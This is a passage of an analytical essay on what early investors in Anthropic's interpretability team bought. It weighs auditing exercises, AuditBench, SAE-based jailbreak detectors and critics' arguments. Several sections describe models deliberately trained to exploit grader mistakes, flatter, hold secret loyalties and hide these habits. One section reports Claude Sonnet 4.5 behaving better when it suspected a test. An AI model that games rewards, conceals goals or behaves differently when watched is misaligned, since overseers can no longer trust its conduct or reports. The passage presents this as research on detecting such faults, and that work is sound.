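The team did its work on the framework, induction heads and superposition while the early capital was nearly all the money Anthropic had. Its findings in models that customers could buy all came later. The team had at most about ten people before Google invested and 17 a little over a year later, so the early capital did not pay for a large team. In January 2024, the team wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that growth had given it more capacity.

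The later results depended on the earlier ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* ended with a list of possible solutions, including the one that became dictionary learning. So the early capital seems to have paid for identifying the problem and a rough approach to it, and the later money for applying that approach at scale.

Researchers outside Anthropic could also work from that list. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, a small AI safety company, published early results from sparse autoencoders on toy data. In September 2023, a few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, a mostly independent group led by Hoagy Cunningham, who later joined Anthropic, used them on small open language models. The method would have arrived in 2023 even without *Towards Monosemanticity*, though perhaps not without Anthropic's 2022 paper.

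The researchers have changed as well. Liang's (2026) slides, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, list 16 authors for the paper of the same title. Olah isn't among them, and none of the 16 co-wrote the framework, the induction heads paper or *Toy Models*. The work that early investors funded has reached the 2026 team mainly through published ideas, which any laboratory could use, and through an existing group at Anthropic that new people could join.

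The low cost of the early work weakens the case for buying shares as a way to fund this kind of research. The donors who gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 could easily have afforded $10 million for two years of a team like Olah's, although nobody was offering interpretability researchers grants of that size in 2021. Two of the early papers, on induction heads and on the new formula for neurons, used models that a nonprofit would have struggled to train, but the framework and the work on superposition needed only small ones. The case for putting the team inside a company depends mainly on its work after 2023, when it needed Claude itself and more computing than any interpretability grant would have covered.

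## Does the team count as a success?

On both the seeding view and the commercial view, the interpretability team is an achievement, and the two differ only on who should get the credit. Other companies have copied its methods. But investors who feared AI wanted it to become less dangerous, and a famous research group doesn't guarantee that. Their money also paid for a new AI developer, and Tallinn, for one, worried that this might increase the danger.

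### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether looking inside a model makes it safer by hiding a fault in the model and seeing who finds it. Anthropic's researchers, including Olah, did this in the exercise Amodei described, and published the results in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automated grader that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, the grader supposedly gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Three of the four teams that looked for the fault found it. The fourth was the only one that could neither look inside the model nor search its training data.

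The three successful teams had both advantages, so their success doesn't show which one mattered. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who led the exercise, later said that searching the training data by meaning had worked well. He concluded that it was easier to understand training data without interpretability than he had realised.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared the methods separately. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, to each have one of 14 bad habits, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of planting each habit and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its habit, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results across all the models.

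| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the habit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that started many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three helpers worked only by sending the model text, so they needed no access to its internals. Interpretability tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% without them. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their habit from example conversations. On models trained more strongly against confessing, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse. Sparse autoencoders,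 the networks Anthropic's team uses for dictionary learning, gave little benefit on any kind of model.

This pattern is discouraging because the main reason to look inside a model is that it might be good at hiding something. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use helpful evidence that a tool had given it. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

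### Faults that nobody planted

Anthropic also uses interpretability on models it is about to sell. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers found and suppressed internal representations connected with this suspicion. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on suspecting a test. This may be the best evidence that interpretability makes AI safer, because a developer who only read the model's answers could have overestimated how safe it was.

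No one can check such a finding against a known answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, note that Anthropic mostly hedged when it reported results of this kind for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Their own test uses behaviour that arises naturally and has causes a researcher can check. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short computer program whose inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", and it got the range of the program's random numbers wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30 attempts.

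The researchers collected many cases like this. They showed an AI agent what the model had written and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. The agent could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in words or answered questions about them. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

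Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools that work on planted faults fail on natural ones. When a model is trained to keep a word secret, the word stands out because it shows up in the model's activations even when nobody has mentioned it. But a natural fault usually comes from something already in the prompt, such as the name "max". The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the tool that wrote descriptions stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

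The researchers also looked at four published cases in which Anthropic had used that tool to explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Knowing such causes is useful, but Claude Opus could guess all four from descriptions of the behaviour alone.

The test covered only tools that read activations, not tools that change them, because changing activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent has to predict. So the test doesn't show that tracing circuits is useless, or that it was useless to suppress Sonnet 4.5's suspicion. But the researchers consider the failure a bad sign for harder cases, where nobody can check the answer by editing the prompt. Both this study and *AuditBench* came from an Anthropic fellowship programme, which makes their negative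 results more credible, since the company would presumably have preferred positive ones.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would one day be very useful for safety, it should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. To check this, they built detectors to spot when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals). They trained the detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

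A linear probe, the simple weighted sum described earlier, was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

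The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with small differences in formatting, such as closing brackets, so a detector could have learned to recognize the formatting instead of the harm. The team thought it could probably have found the flaw in other ways.

Other studies also found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several of their apparent successes. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that good early results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative, and admitted that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known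 features in artificial data.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They kept autoencoders as one tool among several and still thought them promising for investigating mysterious failures. But they doubted the method would transform the field, and suspected researchers had put too much effort into it.

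This matters for judging what the early capital bought, because dictionary learning is probably the most influential idea from the team's early work. If it turns out to be only modestly useful, the investors paid for a good scientific idea that is less valuable for safety than people hoped in 2023 and 2024.

### The replies

Marks argued that the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson from its experiment. He said that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into concepts might not produce detectors that work better on new jailbreaks. He also didn't count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to sort prompts and never examine what it has learned. He thought the experiment showed that this task doesn't need interpretability, which was bad news for the whole field more than evidence against sparse autoencoders.

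A member of the DeepMind team answered that the experiment was only part of the reason. Several other attempts to use the method had failed, researchers kept finding new defects in it, and its few successes seemed contrived. If the method were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for it shouldn't have been so hard. I think this puts the burden of proof in the right place, though a method can also look useless because people have tried it on the wrong tasks.

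Marks also thinks a rough understanding of a model is worth having. He puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He argues that more of it lies in cases where training data can't separate good reasoning from bad. For example, one model might report what it believes, while another reports what it expects a person to believe. If the people who write the training examples can't spot their own mistakes, both models will give the same answers on every example. Someone who could see how each model reached its answers could still tell the two apart.

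His own demonstration was a modest one, using a program that guessed people's jobs from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. He and his colleagues picked out and removed the features related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since a developer could put the same effort into collecting better data.

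A DeepMind researcher gave perhaps the best reason to continue the work, which is that questioning a model often explains its behaviour well enough today but may stop working as models become more capable. If so, the early investors bought something like insurance, which could still be valuable even though nobody can yet point to much harm that the team's work has prevented.

### The case that the money did harm

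Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic when he led its first funding round. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". A new developer adds competition, so the others may build stronger models sooner and test them less.

Remmelt Ellen, the critic Tallinn was replying to when he discussed his investment online, made the full case in a 2025 essay. He calls Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they sped up AI while worrying about it and trying to delay some releases. He says the essay is a case against the company, not a balanced analysis.

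Much of Ellen's evidence comes from before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several future founders wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen thinks other companies would otherwise not have spent so heavily on large language models for some years. He notes that Jeff Dean couldn't persuade Google's leaders to combine their efforts on such models until ChatGPT alarmed them. Even if he is right, people who bought Anthropic shares in 2021 didn't pay for GPT-3, though they may have rewarded the people who had built it.

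The investors' money is more closely connected to what Anthropic did next. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back, which supports the founders' claim to be cautious. But in April 2023 the press obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than any available at the time, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. It later released a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, three times as many as ChatGPT, and an early agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance on what already existed. That concession is out of date, because Anthropic's sales have since made it a major competitor in the industry.

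Some early supporters seem to have expected something else. According to another participant in the discussion, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. The writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, came away thinking that Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only its second-best ones. Employees later said that this had been a priority for a time but never a commitment. These second-hand accounts of private conversations suggest that at least one investor misjudged what his money would help to build, but they don't show that anyone misled an investor.

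Ellen also blames the way people promoted interpretability, though he isn't necessarily against Olah's research. He thinks the promotion made the danger look like something researchers could deal with in time, while their colleagues built larger models that were harder to understand. If he is right, the team's fame contributed to the harm by making safety-minded engineers more comfortable joining Anthropic. The argument is plausible, but he offers little evidence of how many people the promotion swayed.

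An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, and that he would have quit if he had stopped thinking the company was good for humanity. He didn't have time to list the errors, so his reply is mainly evidence of what one well-informed insider believes. Another reader argued that if everyone who feared AI refused to work on it, the people left building it would care less about the danger, and a small delay wouldn't be worth that. He added that companies that started later would have had better chips and could have moved faster. Ellen answers this last argument by saying that using more chips now makes manufacturers produce more of them.

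When Ellen asked Tallinn whether the safety work he had funded made up for the extra competition, he agreed that this was an open question and complained that "sign uncertainty sucks". He meant that a donor often can't tell whether the effect of her money is good or bad, let alone how large it is. He also allowed that any difference his investment made might not be visible yet. He thinks the world wouldn't obviously be better without the investment, which is a fair defence against the charge that it plainly did harm, but he isn't claiming that it succeeded.

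### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai turned down the chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic or become biased in its favour. He also didn't want to take part personally in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe.

Tallinn thought Dai was arguing about what happens if every safety-minded investor reasons the same way. Dai replied that he wasn't. He doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for such reasoning to work, and relies instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense morality.

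The difference matters because Tallinn's usual defence is that others would have supplied the money. That is a reply to objections about the effects of his investment, but it has little bearing on Dai's reasons. A person can refuse to take part in something he thinks is wrong even if somebody else will take his place, and an investor's judgement can become biased whether or not his money made a difference. Dai's refusal shows that someone with similar fears could reasonably have decided against the same investment in advance, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has done harm.

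### Can an investor claim only the team?

Suppose a chemical company has an excellent laboratory that studies whether its products are poisonous. A donor who funds only the laboratory can take credit for its discoveries without being responsible for everything the company sells. A shareholder can't do this so easily, because her money also paid for the factories.

Anthropic's early investors were shareholders in the whole company. On the middle estimate in the previous section, about $10 million of the $704 million went to interpretability and $694 million to everything else. If the other spending did harm on average, the investment did good overall only if each dollar spent on interpretability did more than about 69 times as much good as each other dollar did harm. That figure falls to about 13 if the team cost $51 million, and rises to over 230 if it cost $3 million.

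The assumption may be wrong, since the other spending included other safety research, and having a more careful company at the frontier may itself be a benefit. But an investor who argues this is defending the whole company, and can no longer justify her investment by the interpretability team alone.

She might answer that the team couldn't have studied Claude if no one had built it, but much of the early research her money paid for used small models.

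If other investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, but with a smaller interpretability team, then the safety-motivated investors changed only the size of the team. They could take credit for the extra research while accepting little blame for the extra competition. To make this argument, they would need evidence that they protected the research, and none of them seems to have offered any.

### Team, company or field

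The team is a success as a research group, because few research grants achieve as much as it did in its first two years with perhaps $10 million. It is less certain that the team has made AI safer. Its tools have found planted faults and raised a useful doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they often do no better than cheaper methods.

The team is a small part of Anthropic, so judging the company means weighing much more than the team's research. Even brilliant interpretability research could not make up for Anthropic having made a dangerous race worse, and the company wouldn't be a failure because of disappointing research if it had led its rivals to be more careful. Its success depends mostly on whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it, and people who know the company well disagree about that.

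The team had a large and mixed influence on the field of interpretability. It published its methods and trained people who later worked elsewhere, including Neel Nanda. But its success drew other researchers to sparse autoencoders, and if the DeepMind team is right, too many of them spent too long on the method. The researchers who exposed its limits did much of their work on Gemma, Llama and other models that anyone can download. A donor who wants more such testing can fund it with a grant, without buying shares in a company that builds frontier models.
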